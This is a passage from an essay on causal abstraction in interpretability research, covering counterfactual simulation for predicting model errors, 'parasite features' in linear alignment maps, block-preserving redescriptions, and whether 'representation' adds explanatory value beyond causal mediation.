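| RAVEL, different examples in the prompt | 90%, 78% | 0.931 | 0.739 | 0.858 |
| MMLU, added distraction | 65%, 55% | 0.810 | 0.770 | 0.694 |
| UnlearnHP, rephrased prompt | 97%, 92% | 0.772 | 0.739 | 0.648 |

Counterfactual simulation ranked first on eight of the ten changes and improved on the average score of earlier methods by 13.84%. The probe had evidently learned signs of correctness that disappeared along with the dollar sign. Moving the probe to the activations that carry the algorithm's variables helped only a little on that change, raising its score to 0.693. So the advantage of counterfactual simulation came partly from using the right activations and partly from testing what they do.

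This is good evidence that a causal mapping can be useful outside the data that produced it, but it is weaker than the arrow test because a new currency or a rephrased prompt is a smaller step than one from faces to arrows. The method also requires the model to process the new input first, so it can check an answer but cannot predict one from the algorithm alone. When it infers the variable's expected value from the model's own answer, it cannot detect when the model cleanly sets the variable to the wrong value, which philosophers would call misrepresentation.

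Huang and colleagues also found that higher IIA generally went with better prediction, but the relationship broke down as IIA approached 1. Some activations in early layers had strong causal effects and still predicted correctness poorly, probably because the model computes them easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly. When two mappings have similar IIA, Huang and colleagues suggest preferring the one that predicts better. This criterion is close to what Geiger and colleagues want from an explanation, and researchers can measure it.

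### Parasite features

Huang and colleagues used only linear maps, which is consistent with the hope that this restriction would keep the useful mappings and exclude the contrived ones. However, *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that linear maps can also be contrived.

They begin with a thought experiment about a language model that makes English verbs agree with their subjects. An added neuron records the subject's gender, with −1 for masculine and 1 for feminine, but it has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect anything. The model also has a direction in its activation space that controls the verb. The gender neuron's value is g, and the position along the verb direction is n. The model writes "is" when n is below 0 and "are" when n is above 0.

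"The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter" are both singular, so n is −1 for both. We can also describe the same states with the coordinates g and n − g, which are −1 and 0 for the man's sentence. If we replace its g with the woman's value of 1 and keep n − g at 0, then n has to be 1, and the model writes "The man next to the counter are". By the usual test, the subject's gender controls the verb's number, even though the neuron that supplied the gender isn't connected to anything.

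A rotation can do something similar by using a direction halfway between the two, but it moves n by only half the difference in g. Here that would bring n to 0, on the boundary. If the gender neuron's values were −3 and 3, n would reach 2 and the verb would change.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues call the result a *parasite feature*, in which an alignment map joins a direction that separates the inputs to a causally unrelated direction that steers the output. They prove that an invertible linear map can always do this if the inputs form tight enough clusters along the first direction and lie far enough from the output's boundary along the second. They also prove it for rotations, under conditions that are stricter because a rotation cannot amplify a weak signal. The definition is imprecise because "causally unrelated" has no exact meaning inside a large network. They offer conditions that they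 think are generally sufficient for two directions to be causally unrelated, such as that the directions concern unrelated features of the training data.

Their experiments used real models with no added neuron. They allowed a rotation followed by a linear adjustment of just two coordinates, which is only slightly more flexible than ordinary DAS. After training on 400 pairs of sentences, such a map made the subject's gender control the verb's number in the language model Pythia-1B, more strongly than a rotation alone did. In Qwen2-1.5B, intervening at the best layer raised the odds of the target verb form about 17-fold with this map and about 8-fold with a rotation alone. In GPT-2 Medium, both kinds of map raised the odds about 12-fold, so the extra flexibility was unnecessary there.

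This example is easy to reject because the algorithm gives feminine subjects plural verbs, while the model ordinarily writes "the woman is". Addition is more worrying because we would expect a model to compute the carried 1. Llama-3.1-8B gets over 99% of two-digit sums right. If we replace the carry in 27 + 64 with the carry from 18 + 11, which is 0, the answer should fall from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find a carry variable, but the slightly more flexible map found one that passed this test.

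Several checks suggest that it was a parasite:

- **Geometry.** The researchers moved the model's state through the two coordinates and recorded how its answer changed. The direction that separated sums with a carry from sums without one was at right angles to the direction that changed the answer. For real agreement between subject and verb, the two directions could be aligned.
- **Removal.** Deleting the two coordinates reduced accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Deleting random pairs of coordinates left it at 99.12% on average, with a standard deviation of 0.13 points. The small drop is slightly larger than chance would usually produce, and models can sometimes compensate for deleted parts, so this check is suggestive only.
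- **Other amounts.** The same method could make the carry change the answer by any number from 1 to 9 in place of 10, with an accuracy of at least 96.6%.

The last check seems the most damaging. An algorithm could add 27 and 64 by first working out 84 and then adding 7 because there is a carry. With a suitable first step, it gives the right answer to every sum, so Llama's ordinary behaviour cannot rule it out, and swapping the carry changes its answer by 7. If passing the swap test were enough to show that a system runs an algorithm, Llama would be adding in ten different ways at once. This is a smaller version of the triviality problem, and it arises without any exotic non-linear map. None of this shows that Llama lacks a carry variable, since it may store one non-linearly.

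A parasitic mapping can also carry over to new words. Sutter, Yao and colleagues gave Llama sentences such as "The breakfast was impressive and rewarding" and trained a map to make the topic of the sentence, food or entertainment, control whether the model judged it positive or negative. The map worked on nouns and adjectives that were absent from its training, making the target label about 37 times more probable relative to the other. So although the non-linear maps failed on new names, testing for transfer will not expose every bad mapping. Predicting the model's mistakes, as Huang and colleagues did, might be a better test, since a pathway that the model does not normally use should reveal little about when its answers are wrong.

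Requiring a mapping to be linear rules out many possible mappings, and requiring it to be a rotation rules out more. But *Parasite Features* casts doubt on whether either restriction guarantees that a mapping follows the model's own computation.

### Which redescriptions keep variables separate

The gender example worked because the new coordinate n − g mixed two things that the model kept apart. In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) give a general result about such mixing for systems whose variables fall into separate blocks, one for each variable of an algorithm. A one-to-one redescription preserves every constructive abstraction built on those blocks if it does no more than rearrange the values inside each block, in any way, and then move the coordinates to new positions, with each block's label moving along with them. Any other redescription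 breaks at least one of these abstractions.

Their example has two binary variables, X1 and X2, each standing for its own high-level variable. Two new variables replace them: Y1 is XOR(X1, X2), which is 1 when X1 and X2 differ and 0 otherwise, and Y2 is X2. No information is lost, because X1 is XOR(Y1, Y2). But X1 now depends on both new variables, so the two high-level variables no longer have separate blocks. Holding X1 at 0 now means copying the current value of Y2 into Y1, which is not a hard intervention because it doesn't set Y1 to a fixed value.

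The guarantee concerns all abstractions at once, but a particular abstraction may still hold after mixing. Suppose there are four binary variables and the algorithm only needs XOR(X1, X2) and XOR(X3, X4). Replacing X1 with XOR(X1, X3) and X2 with XOR(X2, X3) mixes the blocks. But X3 then appears twice in the first comparison and cancels out, so the algorithm's variables don't change.

This makes the idea that a mapping can be foreign to a system somewhat more precise. If gender and verb number are separate blocks in a language model, replacing n with n − g is outside the safe class. But the theorem takes the blocks and an exact abstraction as given, and researchers need DAS to find them. Zaghw and colleagues leave open how we would recognize the right variables.

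### Whether "representation" adds anything

Everything so far could be put in terms of causes, so why speak of representations? Krakauer and Ramsey press this objection against neuroscience, arguing that "causal mediators", internal states that carry the influence of a stimulus through to behaviour, explain as well as representations do. On this view, once we know that B2 mediates between the two faces and the child's answer, adding that it *means* "the same" explains nothing further.

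Geiger and colleagues cannot easily reject this outright, because on their own account causal role fixes most of the content of intermediate states. They can reply that the content helps with prediction. Knowing only that B2 mediates between faces and answers gives us no particular expectation about arrows. If B2 represents sameness, we expect it to respond to matching arrows as it did to matching faces, and we learn something if it does not.

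A critic could accept that prediction and say only that B2 is a mediator that responds to whether two things are equal. This keeps the prediction about arrows but drops the claim that a child who takes a smirk for a smile has made a mistake rather than run the patched circuit perfectly. Geiger and colleagues can keep that claim only by preferring the simpler algorithm to the more accurate one, and a neuroscientist who sees no reason to do so can work with mediators alone.
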